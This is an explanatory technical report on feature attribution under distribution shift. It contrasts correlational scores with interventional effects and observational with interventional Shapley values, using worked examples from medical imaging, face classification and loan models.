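# Feature Attribution under Distribution Shift: Correlation with a Model's Output versus Causal Effect on It

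## What does it mean for a model to use a feature?

Feature attribution is the study of what a trained machine learning model's output depends on. A feature is anything whose importance someone wants to know: an input variable such as a patient's age, a visible concept such as an ink marking on skin, or a direction in a neural network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute between input and output. An attribution is a score for how much a feature matters to the output. These scores are useful in medicine, for example, because a classifier can do well in testing while depending on something other than the disease.

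Attribution methods are broadly either correlational or causal. Correlational methods score a feature by how it and the model's output vary together across a set of examples. Causal methods change the feature and measure how the output responds, or calculate how it would respond to a small change. The two kinds of method mostly agree when the examples resemble the model's training data, but disagree more often when they don't.

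Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical case in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. Suppose a model estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. It responds to opacities, the cloudy patches that infection can leave in the lungs. X-rays also carry laterality markers, which are letters or metal tokens near the edge of the frame that identify the patient's left or right side. Hospitals use different styles of marker, but because of its training data, this model ignores them. An auditor who has never seen that data collects images from their own hospital, where one style of marker appears mostly on X-rays of patients with pneumonia. The model gives those patients high probabilities because their lungs are cloudy. The marker's presence is therefore correlated with the model's output, so a correlational attribution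 ranks the marker as important, even though erasing it from every image would not change the output.

The scenario is invented, but hospitals do produce data like this. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At one of them, Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had distinctive text marking laterality. Among patients with portable X-rays, pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The label in the corner of an image therefore gave some information about pneumonia, even though it was unrelated to the patient's lungs.

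### Training, audit and deployment

This report distinguishes three datasets. The training data are the examples used to fit the model. The audit data, which some papers call the probe set, are the examples on which someone computes an attribution. The deployment data are the inputs the model receives once people rely on it. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and either the audit data or the deployment data. In the X-ray case, the shift is between the training and audit data, and nothing has yet gone wrong with the model.

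Zech and colleagues measured the other gap, between training and use. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) Ranking the images in the first test set by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

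A follow-up experiment makes it hard to attribute the drop to Indiana's cases being more difficult. When the researchers resampled the training data so that both sources had 5% pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on data from the training hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When they set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but it is clear enough that the network relied more on a patient's hospital when the hospital better predicted the diagnosis.

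An attribution does not show which of these gaps applies to it. As *Feature salience* (2026) points out, attribution methods are typically applied to a single trained model and were not designed to detect a shift. The auditor in the X-ray case gets a plausible ranking of features, with no indication that it describes the hospital's records more than the model.

The marker would be a shortcut for any model trained at that hospital. A shortcut, which many papers call a "spurious feature", is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. Some shortcuts come from the world and some from the way people gathered the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates both with a model that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, so a watery background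 predicts the label even in a perfect sample. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures predicts the label only in that collection. The survey uses the term "shortcut" more strictly than most, only for correlations that a model has come to rely on. An auditor usually finds a suspicious feature before knowing whether the model relies on it.

### Two causal questions

People often confuse the causes of a model's pneumonia prediction with the causes of the patient's pneumonia. Bacteria cause pneumonia but are not an input to the model, while a marker in the corner of an X-ray raises some models' output but does not cause illness. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that a symptom may drive a model's prediction, and that treating the symptom may do nothing for the underlying condition.

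Which question matters depends on who is asking. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant wants to know what would change the verdict of the bank's particular model. The biologist has trained a model on gene activity only as a means of finding genes that affect how a tumour responds to drugs, and would happily swap it for another that fits equally well. (Their paper concerns Shapley values, a family of attributions borrowed from game theory.)

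*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the true features of an object from the values given to the algorithm as input. The two are normally equal, but a person can change the input values without changing the object. For example, an auditor can paint over a marker in an image file without affecting the patient's health. In this framework, the output is the number the program produces, not the disease itself.

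This makes the question about the model much easier to answer. Working out what causes pneumonia from hospital records requires assumptions about how age, ward, scanner and infection affect one another. For the model, we only need to know that the inputs cause the output, which we already know because someone wrote the program that way. Experiments are also easy, since they only require rerunning the model.

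The notation for such experiments comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His do-operator marks the difference between finding a variable at some value and setting it there. Write $f$ for the model, $Y$ for its output and $X_1,\dots,X_n$ for its inputs. Then the average output after setting the first input to $x_1$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_1, X_2, \dots, X_n)],$$

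where the average on the right runs over the other inputs as they normally occur, whatever $x_1$ is. The ordinary conditional average, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1 = x_1]$, runs only over the cases in which $X_1$ happened to equal $x_1$, and in those cases the other inputs may be unusual as well.

In a made-up example of 100 audit images, 45 show both an opacity and the marker, 45 show neither, 5 show only the opacity and 5 show only the marker. The model outputs 0.95 when it finds an opacity and 0.05 when it does not. The average output is 0.86 for the 50 images with the marker and 0.14 for the 50 without it. But stamping the marker on all 100 images gives an average output of 0.50, and so does removing it from all 100. The whole gap between 0.86 and 0.14 is therefore due to confounding, an association between a feature and an output that arises because another feature, in this case the opacity,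 varies with both.

### Information that a model holds and does not use

The marker is in the pixels, so it probably leaves some trace inside the network, and some may count registering it as a kind of use. Neuroscientists and philosophers have long argued over a similar point about brains. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews that debate and distinguishes four properties of an internal state: it may carry information about something, the information may be useful for the task, later stages may be able to read it easily, and later stages may actually use it. The fourth is a matter of causal effect, and the first three do not guarantee it, so a state can hold highly relevant information in an easily readable form and still play no part in behaviour.

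The same gap appears in language models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a simple classifier can predict refusal from one layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not produce the refusal, because an earlier layer may have encoded another concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. To learn whether the layer affects refusal, a researcher has to replace its activations with other values, let the rest of the computation run, and see whether the refusal rate changes. Joshi and colleagues call the classifier's result associational evidence and the result of the replacement interventional evidence, and they hold that associational evidence never justifies an interventional claim.

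A model uses a feature if changing only that feature changes the output for at least some inputs. This definition doesn't require the feature to correlate with the true outcome. Models use some features that do and some that don't, and they leave features of both kinds unused.

| | Correlated with the outcome | Uncorrelated with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | Ink that dermatologists draw around suspicious skin lesions | Overall film exposure, if a model subtracts it to get a cleaner reading of the lungs |
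| Unused by the model | The laterality marker in the auditor's hospital | Small distractor shapes scattered at random in a synthetic test image |

Statisticians have long called the features in the top right cell suppressor variables. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that most of the popular attribution methods they studied give these features credit.

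The columns of the table depend on the dataset. For the same model, the marker may be uncorrelated with pneumonia in the training data, strongly correlated at the auditor's hospital and uncorrelated again at the next one. The rows depend on the model, but they can also depend on the prompt. Janizek and colleagues added purple dots, imitating surgical ink, to synthetic pictures of bare skin and gave them to OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an open model that takes images and text together. On darker skin, the dots raised the probability of "malignant" with or without worked examples in the prompt. On lighter skin, they raised it only without examples, so adding a few examples moved the ink from one row to the other.

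The kind of feature also doesn't reveal whether a model uses it. The hypothetical pneumonia model does not depend on laterality markers, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found networks that did. They had trained these networks like several published COVID-19 detectors, with positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference in marker style between the sources predicted the diagnosis. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. Adding the marker style more common among COVID-19 patients raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so altering the image was not enough to explain the result. Correlations alone might not distinguish these networks from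 the hypothetical pneumonia model.

### Three measures on one example

Janizek and colleagues compute three kinds of score that together cover most of what people mean by "important". The scores below are for the 100 audit images above. Suppose opacity can take any value from 0 (clear) to 1 (cloudy), every audit image has an opacity of exactly 0 or 1, and the output follows the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-5.9(\text{opacity}-0.5)})$. The marker does not appear in the formula.

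| Measure | Definition | Opacity | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational score | Correlation between the feature and the model's output across the audit data | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | Rate at which the output responds to a small change in the feature, averaged over the audit data | 0.28 | 0 |
| Interventional effect | Change in the output when the feature goes from absent to present and all else stays fixed | 0.90 | 0 |

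Sensitivity and interventional effect are both zero for the marker, but they differ greatly for the opacity. Sensitivity measures the local slope of the curve, so it depends on where the audit images fall. They all lie at the two ends, where the curve is flat, and making a cloudy lung slightly cloudier hardly changes a prediction that is already at 0.95. Halfway along, the slope would be about 1.5.

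The correlational score for the marker depends on the audit data in a more damaging way. At a hospital with the opposite habit, where 45 images show only the opacity, 45 show only the marker, 5 show both and 5 show neither, the score would be −0.80 for the same model.

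## Why can a correlation name a feature the model ignores?

The laterality marker scored 0.80 at one hospital and −0.80 at another because it usually appeared with opacities at the first and without them at the second. We can calculate the size of this error by hand if the model is simple enough.

Take a model whose output is a weighted sum of two features, A and B:

$$f = w_A A + w_B B.$$

Rescale both features so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 in the audit data, and let $r$ be their correlation in those data. Raising B by one unit while leaving A alone changes the output by $w_B$. That is B's interventional effect, and in a linear model it is also the sensitivity. A correlational audit instead picks up the covariance of B with the output, which is

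$$\mathrm{Cov}(B, f) = w_A\,\mathrm{Cov}(B, A) + w_B\,\mathrm{Cov}(B, B) = w_B + r\,w_A.$$

The extra term, $r\,w_A$, is A's contribution to B's score. It depends on the model's weight for A and on the correlation between A and B in the audit data, but not on how the model responds to B. Dividing the covariance by the output's standard deviation, $\sqrt{w_A^2 + w_B^2 + 2 r w_A w_B}$, turns it into a correlation, which changes its size but not its sign.

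Suppose $w_A = 1$ and $w_B = -0.3$, so the model depends mostly on A, and B lowers its output a little. The table also includes a model that ignores B.

| Weight on B | Correlation of A and B in the audit data | Covariance of B with output | Correlation of B with output | Interventional effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.88 | −0.3 |
| −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.35 | −0.3 |
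| 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.60 | 0 |

When $r$ is −0.8, the covariance has the right sign but is almost four times too large. When $r$ is +0.6, an auditor would conclude that B raises the output, which is backwards. The sign flips at $r = 0.3$, where the two terms cancel. (The values −0.8 and +0.6 are the ones Janizek and colleagues built into their training and audit images when they tested correlation against sensitivity.)

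If the model ignores B, the covariance is $r\,w_A$, and B's correlation with the output equals its correlation with A. The marker scores 0.80 because that is the correlation between markers and opacities at that hospital.

A's own score is barely affected. Its covariance with the output is $w_A + r\,w_B$, which is 1.24 and 0.82 in the top two rows, and its correlation with the output is above 0.95 in both. Each feature's error is proportional to the other feature's weight, so a correlational audit is least reliable for weak features that occur alongside strong ones. A shortcut in a mostly sound model is often such a feature.

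With more than two features, B's score picks up a term $r_k w_k$ from every other feature $k$ that the model uses. Something similar happens in models that are not linear. If B is either present (1) or absent (0), and A stands for everything else in the image, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid B{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid B{=}0] = \mathbb{E}[f(1,A) - f(0,A) \mid B{=}1] + \big(\mathbb{E}[f(0,A) \mid B{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[f(0,A) \mid B{=}0]\big).$$

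The first term on the right is the average effect of B in the images that have it. The bracket is the gap that would remain between the two groups of images if someone erased B from all of them. For the marker, the effect is 0 and the bracket is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72.

### Omitted variables and large samples

Statisticians call this problem omitted variable bias. It arises when a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with a variable it includes. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) discusses this bias in relation to "M plots". For each value of one input, an M plot shows the model's average output among the cases with that value. If a model depends on two correlated inputs, the M plot for either reflects the effects of both, and Apley considers such plots of little use for assessing what one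 input does.

*Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey written for the insurance industry, gives the example of a hypothetical model that uses people's weight but not their height. The model's M plot for height should be flat, but because taller people tend to be heavier, it looks much like the plot for weight.

More audit data does not help, because the error is a bias. As the sample grows, the measured covariance converges to $w_B + r\,w_A$ rather than $w_B$. A larger sample also makes it easier to mistake an ignored feature for one the model uses. Suppose an ignored feature has a correlation of 0.05 with the output, through some other feature. With 200 images, the standard error is about 0.07, so the auditor would not detect it. With 70,000 images, the correlation is about 13 standard errors from zero. Few pairs of features in real data are exactly uncorrelated, so with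 enough images an auditor will find a "highly significant" association for nearly every concept tested.

### The error does not need a shift

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), Goyal, Feder and colleagues used images they could edit exactly to measure the gap between a feature's correlation with a model's output and its causal effect on that output. Each image showed one red or green bar, and a network learned to tell whether the bar was horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red.

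Changing only the colour of the bars did not change the network's output, so colour had an effect of 0.00. But the average outputs for red and green bars differed by 0.21, almost exactly as the formula predicts. If the two classes are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so a perfect orientation detector that ignored colour would show a gap of 0.20.

In other datasets the network did use colour, but the correlational score overstated colour's effect. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars were red, the true effect was 0.58 and the correlational score was 1.00. The team saw the same pattern after pasting an object into some photographs of bathrooms and showers. When the object was in 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers, its true effect was 0.13 and its correlational score was 0.23.

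None of these experiments relied on a shift between training and audit. A shift matters because it changes $r$. Training tends to give a positive weight to a feature that goes with a positive label, so a correlation will usually at least have the right sign in data like the training data, but we can't rely on this at a new hospital.

We also can't tell from the training data whether a model uses a feature. Goyal and colleagues trained another network on bars with a 90–10 colour split, and it still learned to ignore colour when given enough examples.

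### MONET and audits that need only outputs

Auditors still use correlations, largely because they are easy to get. A correlational audit needs only a set of images and the model's outputs on them. Companies often offer their models only through an API, which returns outputs but hides the network's internals, so gradient-based methods cannot be used. Janizek and colleagues, whose own method needs gradients, acknowledge this advantage of MA-MONET, the correlational method they criticise.

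MA-MONET is an application of MONET, the "medical concept retriever", which Chanwoo Kim, Su-In Lee and colleagues at the University of Washington and Stanford published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. Before MONET, people annotated medical images by hand, which was hard to do on a large scale, according to the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024). MONET is a vision-language model in which one network turns images into vectors and another turns text into vectors in the same space. The group that built it, suinleelab, trained it on 105,550 dermatological images paired with descriptions from the medical literature, according to the group's code repository. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own description and away from those of other descriptions.

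An auditor scores how strongly a photograph shows an ulcer by comparing the photograph's vector with the vector for a phrase about ulcers. The closer the two vectors are, the higher the score. Nobody has to label the photographs, so testing another concept takes little more work than typing its name.

The simplest audit then takes each concept's scores across the images and correlates them with the model's outputs. In symbols, if $Y_{i,k}$ is the score of concept $k$ in image $i$ and $p_i$ is the model's output for that image, the attribution of concept $k$ is

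$$\text{score}_k = \mathrm{corr}(Y_{\cdot,k},\, p).$$

Janizek and colleagues used this formula, with a general-purpose vision-language model called CLIP doing the labelling, as a baseline "akin to MA-MONET".

MA-MONET looks for the causes of a model's mistakes. It groups similar-looking test images into clusters and picks out those on which the model's accuracy is below average. It then pairs each of these with the most similar cluster on which the model does better, and ranks the concepts that are more prominent in the low-accuracy cluster. This requires the correct diagnoses as well as the model's outputs, but no access to the model's internals.

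MONET's developers tested it on classifiers trained at one hospital and used at another. Redness was associated with benign lesions in images from the Medical University of Vienna, but with malignant ones in images from the Hospital Clínic de Barcelona. A classifier trained on the Vienna images did worse in Barcelona, and several of its failing clusters stood out for concepts related to redness. In one of them, the classifier had labelled most of the malignant lesions benign, as it would if it had learned to treat redness as a sign of a benign lesion.

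That is a good lead, and the developers treat the concepts on such lists as hypotheses. But the same confounding can affect errors as well as outputs. Suppose a classifier fails on blurred photographs, and the clinic with the worst camera also marks lesions in purple ink. Purple ink will be more common in the failing cluster, and MA-MONET may list it even if the classifier ignores ink. To check redness in the Barcelona images, someone would have to change their colour and rerun the classifier.

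Correlations are more reliable when the question is about the data. The Allen School describes an audit of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's collection, more than 70,000 close-up images that researchers commonly use to train dermatology models. MONET showed that lesions with an orange sticker beside them were mostly benign. Kim suggests that doctors often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tend to be harmless. This finding is useful even before a classifier exists, because anyone about to train one can see that the stickers could become a shortcut. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, written by MONET's developers, adds that differences between data sources help show which factors affect a model's transfer from one site to another.

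Co-occurrence can also be useful alongside a separate measure of reliance. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) sorts the concepts inside an image classifier by both. A correlational audit would tend to overrate concepts that often accompany a class but that the classifier doesn't rely on. The paper's method flags a concept as spurious when the classifier relies on it even though it rarely accompanies the class in unbiased data. Its examples are graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird".

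### Balancing the audit data

An auditor can remove the unwanted term, $r\,w_A$, by making $r$ zero. If A and B vary independently in the audit data, the covariance of B with the output is $w_B$, whatever the weight on A. In the marker example, the auditor would use equal numbers of images with both features, neither, only the opacity and only the marker. The average output is then 0.50 both with and without the marker.

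Balancing an ordinary collection can mean discarding most of it. Of the 100 images in that example, only 5 show an opacity alone and 5 a marker alone, so a balanced subset would contain 20 images. The auditor could keep all 100 and give the rare combinations nine times the weight, but the answer would still depend heavily on those 10 images. If a combination never occurs, neither approach works, and someone has to make the missing images.

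*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studies software that classifies faces by gender. An earlier study had tested three commercial systems on portraits of members of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa, and found the highest error rates for dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers and saw the same pattern on a replica of that test set. But few of the men in those portraits have long hair, and almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair. Skin colour was therefore correlated with hair length among the women, and hair length could itself affect a gender classifier.

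To separate the two, the team used a face generator to make grids of matched synthetic portraits. One grid might vary skin tone along one side and hair length along the other, while the rest of the face stayed as constant as the generator allowed. A generator trained on biased photographs may change age or expression along with hair length, so human annotators rated the images, and the team used the ratings to correct for any remaining correlation.

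The parliamentary portraits had suggested that gender and skin colour were sources of error, while the matched portraits suggested gender, hair length, age and facial hair. If short hair is causing the errors, adding more dark-skinned women to the training set may be the wrong fix.

The experiment used the team's own two classifiers, so it does not rule out an effect of skin colour in the commercial systems. It also does not invalidate the earlier error rates. Dark-skinned women in that test set did get worse results, which matters to the people affected whether or not skin colour was the cause. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) later applied the same idea to software that decides whether two pictures show the same person, varying pose, age, expression and lighting in the same way for every synthetic face.

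### Adjusting by regression

An auditor who cannot rebalance the images can try to correct for A afterwards. A regression of the output on A and B together gives B the coefficient

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(B,f) - r\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,f)}{1 - r^2} = \frac{(w_B + r\,w_A) - r\,(w_A + r\,w_B)}{1 - r^2} = w_B.$$

In the example with $r = 0.6$, this is (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.82) / 0.64 = −0.3, which is the right answer, computed from the same data that had given the wrong sign. For the X-rays, the auditor could compare cloudy lungs only with cloudy lungs and clear lungs only with clear lungs. Within each group, the marker would make no difference to the model's output.

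This works only if the auditor has measured every feature that the model uses and that is correlated with B, and if the regression has roughly the right form. If A and B always occur together, $1 - r^2$ is zero and the formula is undefined.

Measuring A badly is nearly as much of a problem as not measuring it. Suppose the model uses only A, the true correlation between A and B is 0.6, and the auditor's labels for A have a correlation of 0.8 with its true values, with errors unrelated to B. Adjusting for these labels lowers B's score from 0.60 to 0.28, when it should be zero. Labels from a vision-language model will contain some error, so this problem affects any attempt to fix a MONET-style audit by regression.

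Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* how far real adjustments can be from the ideal. They ran one network that recognises 365 kinds of scene on two collections of photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, in which people had labelled objects and their parts. For each collection, they fitted a regression that predicted the network's output from all the labelled concepts at once, with a penalty that favoured short explanations.

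Explanations of the same network often had little in common when they used different datasets. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Dog was a leading concept for "corn field" with Pascal but not with ADE20k, and dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences between the datasets cause the explanations to differ. Missing labels could have the same effect, because if the ice is unlabelled, a regression can only assign its influence to something else in the picture.

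They advise auditors to choose images similar to the model's training data. This should make a reversed sign less likely, but the coloured bars show that a feature the model ignores can get a positive score even without any shift. Outside auditors also often cannot follow this advice, since many developers release a model without its training data.

Goyal and colleagues doubt that adjustment can work for photographs. Too many things affect both whether a concept appears in a picture and what else the picture contains, and nobody has a full list of them. Holding the pixels fixed doesn't help, because that also fixes the concept. Goyal and colleagues focused instead on ways to change the concept in the image.

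## Do Shapley values report the model or the data?

Shapley values are a standard way to explain models that use tables of data, such as medical records and loan applications. One version is causal and another is correlational. Papers and software often call both "Shapley values", so an auditor can compute the correlational version without realising it and give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

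Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered how a team should divide its winnings when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. In his solution, players join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the winnings rise when they join. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible joining orders. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as players. The winnings are the difference between that prediction and the model's average output.

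As a formula, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and the value function $v(S)$ is the model's output given only the features in $S$. The bracketed term is the change in that output when feature $i$ is added to $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

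In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the four conditions that uniquely determine this formula. The scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero, and adding two games together adds their scores. An exact calculation covers every subset of features, which means more than a million subsets for 20 features, so most software either samples the subsets or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

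These conditions don't determine what $v(S)$ should be. A pneumonia model can't run on only part of an X-ray, such as a marker, so someone has to decide how to fill in the missing features.

### Two ways to fill in the missing features

Chen and colleagues compare the two main options, which they call observational and interventional. Other papers call them "conditional" and "marginal".

| | Observational | Interventional |
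|---|---|---|
| Value function $v(S)$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ |
| Source of the missing features, $\bar S$ | Only cases that share the known values | All cases, whatever the known values are |

The interventional version preserves the relationships among the missing features but removes their dependence on the known ones. It differs from the conditional version in the same way that setting a variable to a value differs from observing that value.

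For each of the 45 audit images that show both an opacity and a marker, the model's output is 0.95. Its average output is 0.50, so the Shapley values divide the difference of 0.45 between the two features. The opacity alone determines the output, so adding the marker second changes nothing under either version. If the marker is added first, the observational version averages the output over the 50 images with a marker and gets 0.86, a rise of 0.36. The interventional version averages over all 100 images and gets 0.50, which is no rise. Averaging over the two orders gives the marker an observational score of 0.18 and an interventional score of 0.

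At the hospital with the opposite habit, where markers mostly appear on images of clear lungs, the scores for an identical image are different:

| Where the auditor works | Marker, observational | Opacity, observational | Marker, interventional | Opacity, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers usually accompany opacities | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Markers usually appear without opacities | −0.18 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.45 |

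So observational Shapley values have the same problem as the correlations in a MONET-style audit. They look more rigorous and always add up to the right total, but the marker's score still changes sign when the auditor uses data from a different hospital.

### A score for an input the model never reads

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, whose output does not depend on $x_2$. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal in the data.

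With the observational value function, the average output is 1/2. If we know only $x_2$, we also know $x_1$, so the expected output is $x_2$. When $x_2$ joins first, it gets credit for $x_2 - 1/2$, which equals $x_1 - 1/2$. When it joins second, it gets nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x_1 - \tfrac12) + 0\big] = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac14,$$

or 1/4 when both inputs are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0. With the interventional value function, fixing $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ at its usual average of 1/2. The second input gets no credit in either order, so $\phi_2 = 0$.

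This is consistent with Shapley's condition that a player who contributes nothing gets a score of zero, because the condition applies to the value function, not the model. The observational value function depends on $x_2$, since $x_2$ carries information about $x_1$.

If the two inputs have correlation $r$ instead of always matching, the observational score becomes $\frac{r}{2}(x_2 - \frac12)$. The model is still $f = x_1$, but the score shrinks to zero as the correlation disappears and changes sign when the correlation does.

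Features that the model does use have a similar problem. The earlier linear model has a weight of 1 on A and −0.3 on B. For a case one unit above average on both, B's observational score is $-0.3 + 0.65r$ if the features follow a normal distribution. The score is −0.82 when $r = -0.8$. When $r = 0.6$, it is +0.09, so B again appears to raise the output even though it lowers it. The error is smaller than in the covariance, partly because B gets credit for A's effect in only one of the two joining orders.

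For any linear model with weights $\beta_i$, the interventional score is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average. Setting feature $i$ to its value shifts the output by this amount no matter which features came before it, so every joining order gives the same credit. Correlations in the audit data drop out, but the average does not. If a model's output rises with age, a 60-year-old gets a positive score for age at a clinic with young patients and a negative one at a clinic with old patients. Both scores are correct, because they compare the patient with different people.

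### Which version did SHAP intend?

The ambiguity dates from the 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee that introduced SHAP, the software that popularised Shapley values in machine learning. They defined their scores with observational averages. Those averages are hard to estimate, so the software approximated them with interventional ones, under the simplifying assumption that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the observational averages more accurately.

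Janzing and colleagues think this made SHAP worse. They argue that the theory was wrong and that the supposed approximation was already the right quantity, because it gives the effect of setting the model's inputs.

Their experiments add less than this argument does. They computed both kinds of score for linear models, using simulated data and recordings from smartphone motion sensors, and found smaller errors for the interventional scores. But they measured error against $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which for a linear model is the interventional Shapley value. The experiments therefore show how much the two versions can differ, but they give no reason to prefer the interventional scores to someone who rejects that measure of error.

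The usual objection to interventional scores is that they can require running the model on impossible combinations of inputs.

### When is credit for an unused feature helpful?

Chen and colleagues accept that observational scores give credit to features the model doesn't use, but they don't consider this a fault in every application. They tested the two versions on three problems.

In the first, they used an American health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional score was zero, but its observational score was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs. Adding body mass index to the list of features to explain also lowered the importance of the four inputs, although the model had not changed.

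Chen and colleagues see a possible use for this when a lender removes a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, from a model that still depends on it indirectly through correlated inputs. An observational score for the missing characteristic could reveal that dependence, though they acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies. With either method, the result applies to the population in the audit data, and the auditor still has to find out which inputs are responsible.

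The second problem concerns loan applicants who want to know how to change a model's prediction. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional and by observational Shapley values, then set up to ten of them, in order, to the population average. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one.

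They could have predicted the winner, since in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change that comes from setting a feature to its average. The size of the gap is more informative. It shows that the observational ranking would have sent applicants after features that make little or no difference to the lender's model. (The test measures the model's prediction, not whether an applicant would actually repay.)

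The third problem comes from cancer biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity in patients with leukaemia, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response equal to the summed activity of those 40 genes plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by their average score. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes.

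A Lasso tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Interventional scores reproduce that choice, so if the Lasso selected the wrong gene, the causal one gets a score of zero. Observational scores spread the credit across the group. That also raises the scores of genes that merely correlate with a causal one, but a biologist choosing candidates for further experiments may accept a few false leads.

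Changing the model can also spread credit among correlated features. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which tends to share weight among correlated genes, interventional scores recovered more causal genes than they had with the Lasso. The results were about as good as those from observational scores on the Lasso, even though this was the example most favourable to observational scores. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the observational calculation had taken six hours on a laptop. However, this was a single simulation with a linear response.

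Chen and colleagues conclude that neither version is right in general. They recommend interventional scores to users who want attributions that are "true to the model" and say that users who want them "true to the data" may prefer observational scores. Janzing and colleagues reject any use of observational averages to drop features. This disagreement matters less for an audit, because Chen and colleagues also recommend interventional scores for explaining the model itself, which they take to be the aim in most applications.

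Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, also treats the two versions as answers to different questions. He develops confidence intervals for a dataset-wide observational score, which measures how much a feature helps predict the model's output. In simulations with 500 cases, his 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. As with a plain correlation, though, more images from the auditor's hospital would only narrow the interval around the marker's positive score.

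### Effects that pass through other features

Chen and colleagues' loan test changed the chosen inputs and held the others fixed. A real applicant may not be able to do that, since closing a bank account, for example, could change several other entries on the form. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues propose a third version that accounts for these effects.

Heskes and colleagues use the value function $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, where the intervention changes the features in the world, so the missing features change if the known ones cause them. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for an intervention on the numbers someone feeds to the program.

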